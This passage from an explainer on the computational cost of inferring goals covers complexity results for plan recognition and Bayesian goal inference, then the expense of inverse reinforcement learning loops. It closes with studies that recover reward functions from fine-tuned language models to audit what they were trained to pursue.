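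Even the method behind the last row can be slow, because it may have to consider every combination of facts that is the same size as the goal. With 100 facts and five in the goal, there are more than 75 million such combinations.

### From planning to recognition

Recognising a goal by planning for each candidate is at least as hard as planning itself. Suppose there are two candidates, one that the agent can obviously reach and one that may be impossible. An impossible goal can't explain anything the agent does, so a recogniser that always gives the right answer has to determine whether a plan for the second goal exists. Bylander proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete. Recognition of this kind is no harder than that in general, because turning observations into extra goals adds only a few facts and actions per observation and produces another planning problem of the same type.

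The planning problems are therefore NP-hard, since a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as everything in NP. But calling them NP-hard understates the difficulty of the general case. Solutions to a problem in NP can be checked quickly, but a plan might have a billion actions, too many to check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains problems outside NP. If they are right, even a proof that P equals NP would not lead to a fast method for general planning.

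"NP-hard" is about the right description of plan recognition for agents with short plans. If the observer considers only plans up to a moderate length, say no more actions than there are facts, a computer can check any proposed plan quickly, and the problem is NP-complete. Many recognition tests are of this kind, including the blocks problems, whose plans have about a dozen actions.

"NP-hard" is too strong a description when the agent is simply walking somewhere. Helmert (2009), in *Computational complexity of classical planning*, points out that the time planning takes is polynomial in the number of states. However, a short description can produce an enormous number of states. The hall with three doors has only 35, one for each square, and a building with 10,000 positions is still easy for an ordinary route-finding program. If the building also has ten keys that the person may or may not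 be carrying, the number of states rises to about 10 million, and each further key doubles it. When recognition is slow on a plain map, it is usually because the observer solves many easy problems one after another.

### Plan libraries

Programs that use a plan library do no planning, but they can still have to solve NP-hard problems. Under Kautz's rule, for example, a program must find the smallest number of top-level plans that accounts for every observation. Set cover, a well-known NP-hard problem, is a special case of this task. It is to choose the fewest lists from a collection so that every item appears on at least one of them. Here the lists are the plans and the items are the observed actions.

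Marc Vilain showed in *Getting Serious about Parsing Plans* (1990) that recognition in Kautz's general framework is intractable, and identified classes of plans for which it is tractable. He treated recognition as parsing, the task of working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The observed actions correspond to the words, and a library entry that breaks a pasta dish into noodles, sauce and boiling works like a grammar rule that breaks a sentence into a subject, a verb and an object.

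Parsing is fast if the steps of each plan come in a fixed order and the agent finishes one plan before starting another. Each plan then accounts for an unbroken run of observations. Ten observations contain only 55 such runs, compared with 115,975 ways of grouping them if plans can interleave. The parser computes once which plan or part of a plan each run could be, then reuses the stored answer when analyzing longer runs. Its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of observations, so doubling the observations multiplies the time by up to eight.

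This guarantee does not hold for a library that leaves the order of steps open. *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle, 2010) examines how much of the difficulty comes from writing libraries compactly. A single entry with ten steps in any order stands for 3,628,800 different sequences. With such compact libraries, recognition is NP-complete even for one agent. Banerjee and colleagues show that if the designer writes out every sequence separately, recognition takes time polynomial in the size of the input. But that input includes the written-out library, which can be exponentially larger than the original.

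Interleaving is a separate source of difficulty. In *New Algorithms and Hardness Results For Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer (2011) give what they describe as the first rigorous proof that plan recognition is NP-complete for a single agent that interleaves its activities. Kautz's assumption that each new action continues the most recent plan avoids this problem, but only for agents that do one thing at a time.

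If there are several agents, the observer must also work out which agents are working together. Thirty people can form ten teams of three in about 10¹⁸ ways. The 2010 paper proves that recognising team plans is NP-complete even if the library lists every sequence in full. For teams that stay the same throughout, however, the 2011 paper gives polynomial-time algorithms if no team has more than two members, or if the social links between agents form a simple pattern such as a star or a single line. If agents can change teams, the problem is NP-complete even when the links form a line.

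*The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2015) gives a more general analysis. It proves that recognition takes polynomial time for any fixed number of agents, including one, but is NP-complete if the number can vary, even after a single time step. Given the 2011 proof, the polynomial-time result for one agent can't extend to interleaved plans unless P equals NP.

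### If the action probabilities come free

A recogniser based on Bayes' rule does most of its computation to find the likelihoods, which suggests that recognition would be easy if the observer already had them. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) tested this idea on the models of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum. A later journal article, *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2014), addresses the same question.

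The analysis describes each model as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables linked to it. The variables are the agent's states, actions and goals. The table for an action gives its probability for each combination of state and goals, so the observer can look up this probability instead of planning to find it. The observer knows the states and actions and has to find the most probable goals.

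Baker and colleagues had three versions of their model, all of them tractable. In the first, the agent has one fixed goal. In the second, it may change its goal along the way, and in the third, it pursues a series of subgoals that serve a larger one. If the agent may switch between three goals at any point and the observer has seen ten actions, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of goals. The observer can avoid considering them one by one by keeping, after each action, only the most probable sequence ending in each of the three goals. Extending these to the next action takes nine comparisons of an old goal with a new one, or 81 for the whole run.

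This shortcut works because each goal in the network is linked only to its neighbours in time. A network's treewidth measures how tangled its links are. A simple chain has a treewidth of 1, and Blokpoel shows that the three models have treewidths of at most 3, 4 and 5, however long the observer watches. Known inference algorithms take time exponential in the treewidth but polynomial in the size of the network, so a small treewidth keeps inference manageable.

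People often have more than one goal at a time. In Blokpoel's example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble, then sees him reject a sour apple and happily eat a chocolate bar. She concludes that he was hungry and also wanted something sweet. Baker and colleagues' three models can represent this only by treating each combination of goals as a single goal, and 30 possible goals would produce more than a billion combinations. Blokpoel gives each goal its own variable, which keeps the description short, and proves that finding the most probable combination is NP-hard.

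### Turning a logic problem into goals

The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. It shows how to rewrite any 3-SAT problem as a problem of inferring goals, so a fast method for inferring goals would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Each variable in the 3-SAT problem becomes a goal that the agent either has or lacks. Each condition, or clause, becomes an action. The agent is certain to take the action if its goals satisfy the clause, and never takes it otherwise. The observer sees the agent take every action. A small example has three variables and three clauses:

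| Clause | The agent takes the action only if |
| --- | --- |
| A or B or C | it has at least one of the three goals |
| (not A) or C | it lacks A, or has C |
| (not B) or (not C) | it lacks B, or lacks C |

An agent with only goal A would take the first and third actions. It would not take the second, because it has A and lacks C. The observer saw the second action, so this combination has probability 0. An agent with both B and C is also ruled out, because it would not take the third action. Checking all eight combinations leaves three: B alone, C alone, and A with C. If all eight were equally likely at first, each of these three now has probability 1/3. They are also the only combinations that satisfy all the clauses.

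If no combination satisfied every clause, every combination would have probability 0. So the observer can solve any 3-SAT problem by rewriting it in this form and finding the most probable goals. The rewriting is quick because there is one goal per variable and one action per clause, and each action depends on at most three goals, so a table of eight entries is enough to describe each action.

An observer can easily check every combination of three goals, but 50 goals have more than 10¹⁵ combinations. Because inferring several goals is NP-hard, a polynomial-time method for doing so would give one for every problem in NP. This doesn't prove that an observer must check every combination.

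### What makes it easier

An NP-hard problem can be manageable if the quantity that drives up its running time stays small. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if its running time is exponential, or worse, only in some chosen quantity, such as the number of goals, and polynomial in everything else. Blokpoel used this idea to investigate what could explain how quickly people recognise each other's goals.

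Plan recognition is tractable when the observer has few goals to consider. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) prove this in *Intentional communication* with an algorithm that tries every combination of goal values. If there are k goals with v possible values each, there are vᵏ combinations, and scoring each one is quick because the observer has seen all the states and actions. The mother in Blokpoel's example has six combinations to check, since she considers three levels of hunger, each with or without a wish for something sweet. The work grows only polynomially with the length of the sequence she watches.

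In this proof, k is the number of goals the observer considers, not the number the agent has. An observer might consider 50 goals but know that nobody pursues more than two at once. That leaves 1,276 combinations, including no goal, which are still easy to check. If agents can pursue up to five at once, there are about 2.4 million.

Blokpoel also argues that inference is tractable if one combination of goals is far more probable than the rest, because a search can then discard most alternatives early. Suppose the search decides on one goal at a time and drops any partial combination whose probability is below 1/5. The partial combinations at each stage exclude one another, so at most five can have a probability of 1/5 or more. With 50 goals that the agent either has or lacks, the search examines no more than 500 partial combinations.

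But this works only if the prior times the likelihood is high before the observer rescales the products to add up to 1. That requires a combination that was likely from the start and made the observed actions nearly certain. If the right goals give each action a probability of 0.9, the likelihood of 50 actions is already down to about 0.005. After rescaling, even a combination with a tiny product can reach 100%, as happens in the reduction from 3-SAT whenever the clauses have exactly one solution. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that problems with at most one solution are essentially as hard as 3-SAT in general. So the guarantee doesn't extend to the rescaled probability, which is the one in Blokpoel's example.

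An observer who wants to know about only some of the agent's goals faces a further difficulty, because the agent's other goals also affect its behavior. Van Rooij and colleagues study how a person interprets someone else's signals. For example, a driver may flash another car to tell its driver that its lights are off, while also trying to drive safely and stay on the right route. To work out what the signal means, the other driver has to allow for every combination of these background goals. Ten background goals give 1,024 combinations. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that the problem stays hard even if there is only one message to identify and one interpretation of it is almost certain. It becomes tractable if there are few background goals and either few messages or one clearly dominant interpretation.

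Plan recognition stays hard in general even when each goal has only two possible values, because the reduction from 3-SAT uses only the values "has it" and "lacks it". Observing more actions doesn't guarantee an easy problem either. Blokpoel points out that one can pad the sequence with any number of actions that the agent would take whatever its goals were.

Plan recognition also stays hard when the observer sees only a few actions. Van Rooij and colleagues show this with a different puzzle, finding k people in a large group who all know one another. They number everyone in the group and use yes-or-no goals to write each chosen person's number in binary. With 1,000 people, identifying one person takes ten goals, so identifying three takes 30. They then use two actions to check that the three are different people, and three more to check that each pair know each other. The number of goals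 rises with the size of the group, but the number of actions depends only on k, and is 5 when k is three and 54 when k is ten.

This last proof relies on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that no algorithm for the puzzle limits the explosive growth in its running time to the part that depends on k.

### Approximate answers

People and programs could settle for an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best one, but finding one is also NP-hard in general. Although some computer simulations in cognitive science suggest that Bayesian models are easy to approximate, the small example above shows why approximation can be hard. In that example, every combination of goals has a probability of either 0 or 1/3. Suppose a method guarantees an answer at least one per cent as probable as the best one. It can't return a combination with a probability of 0, so it has to solve the original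 problem of finding a combination that satisfies all the clauses.

*Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015) distinguishes four ways for an explanation to be approximately right. It may be nearly as probable as the best one, resemble it, rank close to it, or come from a method that is likely to find it. Finding an explanation that meets any one of these standards is intractable in general. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) shows that random sampling is also intractable in general. If only one combination of 50 possible goals fits the observations, a sampler with no hint as to which one has about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of being right on each guess.

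Approximation may still work in some cases despite these proofs. Van Rooij and colleagues accept the simulation results but argue that they can hold only for inputs with some property that the method exploits. Blokpoel adds that if people do approximate, the approximate method is the real theory of what they do, and somebody has to show that it is fast. A person or program may also give up the guarantee and accept that some answers will be wrong.

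Such a compromise is most needed when there is no short list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) observes that most models of human goal inference assume a small, fixed set of possible goals and only compare their probabilities. These models don't explain how people think of plausible goals when there are too many to list.

### Hard problems and ordinary ones

All of these are worst-case results. Their proofs often use strange problems, in which an agent acts like a computer working through its memory or chooses actions that encode a set of logical clauses, and few agents behave in these ways.

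*Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) uses the travelling salesperson problem to illustrate how an NP-hard problem can be easy for some inputs. The problem asks for a route of limited length that visits every city once and returns to the start. If all the cities lie on a circle, the salesperson can go around it, and the problem remains fairly easy if only a few cities lie inside the circle. A program may be fast because its inputs have a regularity like this, even if its programmer doesn't know what the regularity is.

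Bylander was already aware of this gap in 1994. Several studies had found that NP-complete problems were hard only within narrow ranges, but there was little similar research on PSPACE-complete problems. In separate work, Bylander had shown that most planning problems drawn at random under certain assumptions could be solved efficiently. Whether that helps an observer depends on how closely the agent's problems resemble the random ones.

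A designer also can't guarantee speed just by restricting what planning problems can express. Bylander notes that interesting problems seem to need actions with several preconditions and with effects that make some facts true and others false, and a language that allows such actions is too expressive to guarantee planning in polynomial time. Restricting it further would leave out things the planner needs to know about the world. In practice, designers can instead keep the general language and develop methods that exploit the structure of particular kinds of problem. The speed of those methods has to be measured separately for each kind, because the proofs allow for a planner that takes a second per call on problems about blocks but might not finish at all on problems in a kitchen.

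## Why does inverse reinforcement learning solve one learning problem after another?

Plan recognition tests a fixed list of goals, whereas most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms search for a reward function. They guess one, find a policy that does well under it, compare that policy with the observed behaviour, adjust the reward to reduce the difference, and repeat. *A Differential Dynamic Programming Framework for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a two-level design shared by existing approaches, in which an outer loop updates the reward and an inner loop finds a policy for it.

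The inner loop usually has to run again after each change to the reward because even a small change can alter the best action in distant states. If the new reward penalizes crossing one square in a corridor, an agent several rooms away may set out in a different direction. The observer can't tell which actions will change without solving the forward problem again, or at least checking whether the old solution still holds.

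### Solving for one reward

Value iteration is a standard exact method for solving a small Markov decision process (MDP). For each state, it keeps an estimate of the total reward the agent can still collect from there. In each sweep, it goes through all the states and calculates the value of each action, which is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. If an action has several possible outcomes, it averages over them, weighted by their probabilities. The highest action value becomes the state's new estimate.

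In the hall with three doors, suppose the reward is −1 for every step until the person reaches the left door. All the values start at 0, and after one sweep every square except the door has the value −1. After two sweeps, the squares next to the door still have −1 and the rest have −2. Each sweep extends the correct values one square further from the door, so the opposite corner, ten steps away, has the right value after ten sweeps. That takes 35 squares × 4 moves × 10 sweeps, or 1,400 updates. The best policy is then to step to the neighbouring square with the highest value.

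Many MDPs have no natural end point, so researchers multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ, slightly below 1, for every step the agent has to wait for it. Each sweep then multiplies the largest possible error by γ. With γ at 0.9, a hundred sweeps reduce this error to less than a thirty-thousandth of its original size. With γ at 0.99, which gives distant rewards more weight, reducing it a hundredfold takes about 460 sweeps.

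A problem with 100,000 states, five actions and 100 sweeps needs

100,000 × 5 × 100 = 50 million updates

for one reward function. At a billion updates per second, this takes a twentieth of a second, provided each action has only a few possible outcomes. Solving an MDP of this size once is therefore easy. IRL gets expensive when the observer has to do it for thousands of rewards, or when the number of states is much larger.

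### If the observer knows the whole policy

IRL does not always need an inner loop. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts with an observer who knows what the agent would do in every state, so the observer doesn't have to search for a policy. It only has to find a reward under which the agent could never gain by departing from its policy for a single step, because if no single departure helps in any state, a longer series of departures can't help either.

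For a hall with 35 squares and four moves, that makes 35 × 3 = 105 conditions, one for each move the agent does not choose. They have the form

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R is the list of unknown rewards, one per state. P_a is a table of the probabilities of going from each state to each other state if the agent takes action a, P_π is the same table for the agent's own choices, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying R by the inverted matrix gives the value of each state to an agent that follows the policy. Each condition therefore requires the agent's own action to lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those action a leads to.

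All of these conditions are linear in the rewards, so a linear program can find rewards that satisfy them in polynomial time. Many rewards would satisfy them, so the program also needs a criterion for choosing among them. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) restates a version that favors rewards that make the agent's action much better than the next best one in each state, and penalizes large rewards. The observer solves this program once, but it can be large. For the problem with 100,000 states and five actions, it has 400,000 conditions on 100,000 unknowns.

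Observers rarely know the whole policy. Someone who walks once from the near wall to the left door shows what they do in seven of the 35 squares. Ng and Russell have another algorithm for this case, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains step by step. It starts with a random policy. A linear program picks the reward that makes the agent's recorded runs look best compared with that policy. A reinforcement learning algorithm then finds the best policy for that reward, and the next round compares the agent's runs with this policy too. The observer has to solve this forward problem in each round to learn what else an agent with that reward could have done.

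### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee for this loop. They describe each state by a set of features, such as whether a car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. A policy's feature expectations are the average discounted totals of each feature over a run. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same average reward whatever the weights are, so the observer can search for a policy that matches the agent's totals without knowing the true weights.

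The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the agent does better than every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights by reinforcement learning.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations and go back to step 2.

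Suppose each door in the hall has a feature that is 1 when the person arrives there and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. A person who reaches the left door in seven steps has a total of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, for the left door and 0 for the others. If the algorithm's first policy leads straight to the middle door, its total for that door is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The widest margin comes from a positive weight on the left door and a negative weight on the middle one. The best policy for these weights leads to the left door, its totals match the person's, and the algorithm stops after solving one forward problem.

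The policy is right, but the reward is doubtful. It implies that the person dislikes the middle door, and the only basis for this is that the algorithm's first policy happened to go there. Abbeel and Ng say that their method may never recover the true reward. That is a problem for an observer who wants to know the agent's goal, though not for an engineer who wants a car to drive like the expert.

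With k features and a tolerance of ε, the number of rounds is at most of the order of

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

The number of states does not appear in this formula and affects only the work of solving the MDP in each round. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares with 64 features and a γ of 0.99. If the tolerance is 1% of the largest possible total reward, the formula gives over five million rounds, ignoring its constant factor. Their test ran for 30 rounds. Each round used value iteration, and one sweep of the grid makes 65,536 updates. At 460 sweeps per round, 30 rounds would take about 900 million updates, which a modern computer could do in seconds.

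### The maximum-entropy gradient

Abbeel and Ng's method leaves open which of the many policies with the right feature totals the agent is following. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle this by choosing the probability distribution over paths that matches the totals and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. In a predictable environment, that gives

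P(path) ∝ exp(total reward along the path)

Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. The observer then looks for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The direction in which to adjust them is the gradient:

gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

The observer computes the observed counts once, by averaging the features over the recorded paths. The expected counts are averages over the paths that an agent with the current weights would take, so the observer has to work out how such an agent behaves each time the weights change.

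Suppose a driver has three routes to work, with 6, 3 and 0 miles on main roads. Over three mornings, the driver takes the first route twice and the second once, for an average of 5 main-road miles. The observer starts with a weight of 0 on main-road miles and adds a tenth of the gradient to that weight after each calculation.

| Weight | Probability of each route | Expected miles | Observed − expected |
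| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 54%, 30%, 16% | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.29 | 62%, 26%, 11% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 0.41 | 73%, 21%, 6% | 5.0 | 0 |

Each new weight changes the probabilities of all the routes, so the observer has to recompute them for every row. This is easy with three routes, but a city has too many to list, since 20 junctions with two ways on from each already allow more than a million. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by making two passes through the MDP. The backward pass resembles value iteration, except that it adds up the contributions of all the ways to continue from a state instead of keeping only the best. This gives a policy, the probability of each action in each state. The forward pass follows this policy from the starting point to find how often the agent visits each state, and hence the expected feature counts.

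Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network with over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (turns from one segment to another). If each pass takes 100 steps and covers every action at each step, the two passes need 180 million updates. Each destination makes a slightly different MDP, so if the roughly 1,850 training trips all had different destinations, one adjustment of the weights would take about 333 billion updates. They considered only a smaller set of reasonably good paths, which they say made the method significantly faster.

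A later version of this method handles chance events more carefully. Gleave and Toyer (2022) call it the most popular formulation of IRL in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### Sampling thousands of rewards

The methods above return one reward or one policy, but many rewards fit the same behaviour. The answer therefore depends on the rule for choosing among them, such as the widest margin or the highest entropy. To find out how uncertain the answer is, an observer has to examine many rewards, which multiplies the work.

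Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), apply Bayes' rule to whole reward functions. Their likelihood has the same form as the one in Baker and colleagues' model of how people infer goals:

P(action | state, R) ∝ exp(β × Q*(state, action, R))

Q* is the total reward the agent can expect under R if it takes the action now and acts optimally afterwards. Nobody can compute the full distribution over reward functions directly, so the program draws samples from it. The program takes small random steps between reward functions, accepting or rejecting each step so that it visits the more probable ones more often.

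To evaluate a step, the program must compute Q* for the new reward, which Ramachandran and Amir call "an expensive operation". Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, reduces this computation by storing the best policy for the current reward. After a small change to the reward, it evaluates the old policy and checks whether a different action in any state would now be better. If not, the old policy is still optimal, and if so, a few rounds of policy improvement are usually enough to fix it. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later made the computation at each step much simpler.

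Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with N states, PolicyWalk needs on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps to come within ε of the correct distribution. N² is a million for 1,000 states, the most they tested, and ten billion for 100,000. The proof also requires the largest allowed reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. The likelihood depends only on β multiplied by the rewards, so shrinking the rewards without raising β amounts to assuming a more erratic agent, although Ramachandran and Amir regard the shrinking as harmless because the observer can scale the rewards up again afterwards. The guarantee is therefore weakest for large problems with reliable agents.

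If the observer solves each sample from scratch, even 10,000 samples require 500 billion updates for the problem with 100,000 states.

One of Ramachandran and Amir's tests shows how a problem can become too large for this kind of calculation. In a set of adventure games, an agent searches a dungeon for treasure, and the state records its position and yes-or-no facts such as whether it has the key and whether the door is locked. Thirty such facts allow about a billion states. The table assumes five actions, 100 sweeps and a billion updates per second.

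| States | Updates for one reward | Updates for 10,000 rewards | Time for 10,000 rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 5 billion | 5 seconds |
| 100,000 | 50 million | 500 billion | 8 minutes |
| 2³⁰ (30 facts) | 537 billion | 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 62 days |
| 2⁴⁰ (40 facts) | 550 trillion | 5.5 × 10¹⁸ | 174 years |

With 30 facts, one reward takes more updates than 10,000 rewards did with 100,000 states. Describing the reward with a few features leaves the observer fewer numbers to find, but value iteration still has to sweep through every state.

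### Computation, interaction and demonstrations

Papers on IRL use "efficient" for three kinds of savings. A method can save computation, which is the number of updates a computer makes. It can save interaction, which is the number of times the observer tries an action in the real environment or a simulator. Or it can save demonstrations, which are recorded runs of the agent.

A method can need little interaction with the environment but a lot of computation, or the reverse. Ziebart and colleagues had a map of the roads, so they needed no interaction, but they had to make many passes over the map. An observer without a model of the environment must learn how it works by trying actions or from records of what happened when others acted. Komanduru and Honorio study an observer who knows the agent's policy but has to estimate where each action leads. They show that if some reward makes the agent's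 actions strictly better than the alternatives, on the order of n² log(nk) samples are enough to find a reward that makes the policy optimal, where n is the number of states and k the number of actions. The observer needs more samples when that advantage is smaller, and no finite number is enough if ties are unavoidable.

The number of demonstrations need not grow with the number of states. Abbeel and Ng prove that

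2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough for their method to reach the expert's performance, to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For their grid, with an ε of 1% of the largest possible total and a δ of 5%, that is about ten million. It is a guarantee for the worst case, and in their experiments they used between one and 100,000.

Results of this kind, called sample complexity results, measure how much data a method needs. A method that needs little data may still take a very long time to compute its answer.

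### Neural networks in the inner loop

A robot that works from camera images has no list of states to go through one by one. Deep IRL uses neural networks to represent the reward, the policy or both, because they can generalise from the states they were trained on to similar ones. The inner loop then trains the policy network gradually through trial and error. Cao and colleagues point out that this training may take many epochs to converge, which makes IRL as a whole inefficient.

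Suppose the inner loop takes a million steps of practice and the outer loop adjusts the reward 100 times. If every round starts from scratch, the total is 100 million steps. That would take about 28 hours in a simulator running at 1,000 steps per second, and almost four months on a physical robot taking ten actions per second.

Stopping the training early saves time but can mislead the observer. If the resulting policy differs from the observed behaviour, the reward may be wrong or the policy may need more training, but the outer loop adjusts the reward in either case.

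Despite these costs, deep IRL has been used on real robots. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) learned complex rewards from human demonstrations on a real robot, with a modest number of samples and without knowing in advance how its movements would affect the world. An observer that has the equations of motion can replace trial and error with a numerical solver. Cao and colleagues do this, and they also reduce the work of the outer loop. Their solver still takes at least tens of iterations to find a good trajectory, but they use the conditions that trajectory satisfies to calculate how it would change with the reward, so they don't have to trace the reward's effect back through every iteration. The method, which they tested on four simulated robots and a real quadrotor drone, still solves a forward problem for each new guess at the reward.

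### Is it harder than reinforcement learning?

Whether IRL deserves its reputation for being inherently harder than reinforcement learning, the problem it repeatedly solves, depends on what the observer wants to find. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, note that finding a single reward that fits is trivial, since a reward of zero everywhere always fits. By that standard, IRL is easier than reinforcement learning. The harder task is to find all the rewards that fit.

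If the observer knows the agent's policy and how the environment works, there is a formula for them, which goes back to Ng and Russell:

reward(s, a) = V(s) − average of V over the next states − penalty(s, a)

V can be almost any assignment of values to states. The penalty can be any amount from zero up, except that it must be zero for the actions the agent takes. (If the agent has a deadline, V can also depend on how much time is left.)

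For the person in the hall, if V is minus the number of steps to the left door and the penalties are suitable, the formula gives a reward of −1 for every step until the person arrives, which is the natural description of the goal. If V is instead zero everywhere and the penalty is 1 for every move the person would not make, the formula describes someone who has no interest in any door and simply prefers these moves. Both rewards explain the walk perfectly, and both take very little computation.

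The observer usually has to learn the environment and the policy from data, and the amount of data can be large. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the observer a simulator that can start in any state, try any action and reveal what the expert would do there. They prove that finding the set of fitting rewards can still require a number of queries of the order of

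(H³SA / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

for S states, A actions, runs of H steps, an error of at most ε and a probability of failure of at most δ. This is a lower bound, so no algorithm can do better in the worst case, except by a constant factor. They also show that simply querying every state and action equally often comes close to it.

The S in the second bracket means that doubling a large number of states roughly quadruples the number of queries. For 100,000 states, five actions, ten steps, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 5%, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ queries. With such a simulator, the number of queries needed to find one good policy for a known reward grows only about in proportion to S. So in this setting, finding every reward that fits needs more data than ordinary reinforcement learning. The two tasks differ somewhat, though, because the observer in Metelli and colleagues' problem has to learn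 the environment well enough to judge every possible reward.

Zhao and colleagues drop the assumption that the observer can query any state. One of their algorithms learns from a fixed set of recorded data, and the other explores the environment and asks what the expert would do. Both need only polynomial amounts of data and computing time. The algorithm for recorded data adapts a technique from ordinary reinforcement learning called pessimism. It assigns lower rewards where there is little data, so that an agent trained on those rewards won't seek out states the observer knows nothing about. How well the algorithm works depends on how well the recorded data covers the states that matter. Zhao and colleagues conclude that, in a certain sense, IRL is "not much harder than standard RL".

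According to these results, IRL is not in a harder class of problem than reinforcement learning when the states can be listed. This helps much less when a problem is described by facts, because the running time is polynomial in the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of facts. An algorithm whose work grows with the square of the number of states needs about 10¹⁸ operations for 30 facts, and each extra fact multiplies that by four. Bylander's proof that planning is PSPACE-complete applies to problems described in this compact way. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with them, but IRL repeats the difficult calculation for each reward it tries.

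### Language models as the observed agents

Several groups have used IRL to infer what a language model has learned to pursue. Developers commonly adjust these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the language model's outputs and further training, called fine-tuning, makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The direct way to find out how a model would behave under a different reward is to fine-tune a copy on that reward. If each run took an hour, the 30 rounds in Abbeel and Ng's test would take more than a day, and 10,000 sampled rewards would take over 13 months.

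Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied a version of Abbeel and Ng's widest-margin method to two small models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first fine-tuned each model with a known reward to produce less toxic text, then tried to recover that reward from the model's outputs. Their published algorithm includes the usual loop, with new text for each new reward, but the training they describe takes much less computation. It draws 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences at a time from a fixed pool of 1,500 and adjusts the reward so that the non-toxic ones score higher. This changes only one linear layer on top of the frozen language model that supplies the features.

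The recovered rewards told toxic from non-toxic sentences with an accuracy of 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues also used them to fine-tune the original models again:

| Probability of toxic output | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before RLHF | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| After RLHF with the known reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| After RLHF with the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |

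The match for the smaller model is good evidence that the recovered reward works in training. For the larger model it is weak evidence, because RLHF with the known reward had barely changed the model. The researchers also gave the method a large hint by sorting the examples into toxic and non-toxic, which revealed what kind of goal to look for. Even so, the answer was not unique. One run of 60 training epochs produced 60 different reward models, and eight of the good ones differed in how much they rewarded harmless text and punished toxic text.

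Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, deal with this ambiguity by estimating a distribution over rewards. They treat each exchange as a decision with a single step, in which the prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action. The agent then has no future to plan for, so the value of a reply is just its reward, and the observer needs no inner loop. For each prompt, they take one reply from the fine-tuned model and one from the model before fine-tuning, and assume that the reward probably favours the first:

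P(first reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × difference in reward))

The constant α sets how reliably the higher-scoring reply wins. The reward is again a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from the text. Bou and colleagues approximate the distribution over the weights with a bell curve for each weight, and narrow the curves as they add more pairs of replies. The auditor can also identify prompts for which the inferred reward is too uncertain to trust.

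In an optional last stage, Bou and colleagues fine-tune the original model on the inferred reward to check that it would produce the observed behaviour, and compare the result with a run that uses the true reward. In their main experiment, on toxicity, the two runs trained similarly and reduced toxic outputs by similar amounts. This check takes one complete RLHF run for a single reward, the average of the distribution. Repeating it for every plausible reward would bring back the computation that the single-step model avoids.

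*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) uses IRL mainly to train language models on example texts, and also extracts rewards from the trained models. It treats a text as a sequence of decisions, but avoids a separate inner loop by adding a term to the usual next-word prediction objective.

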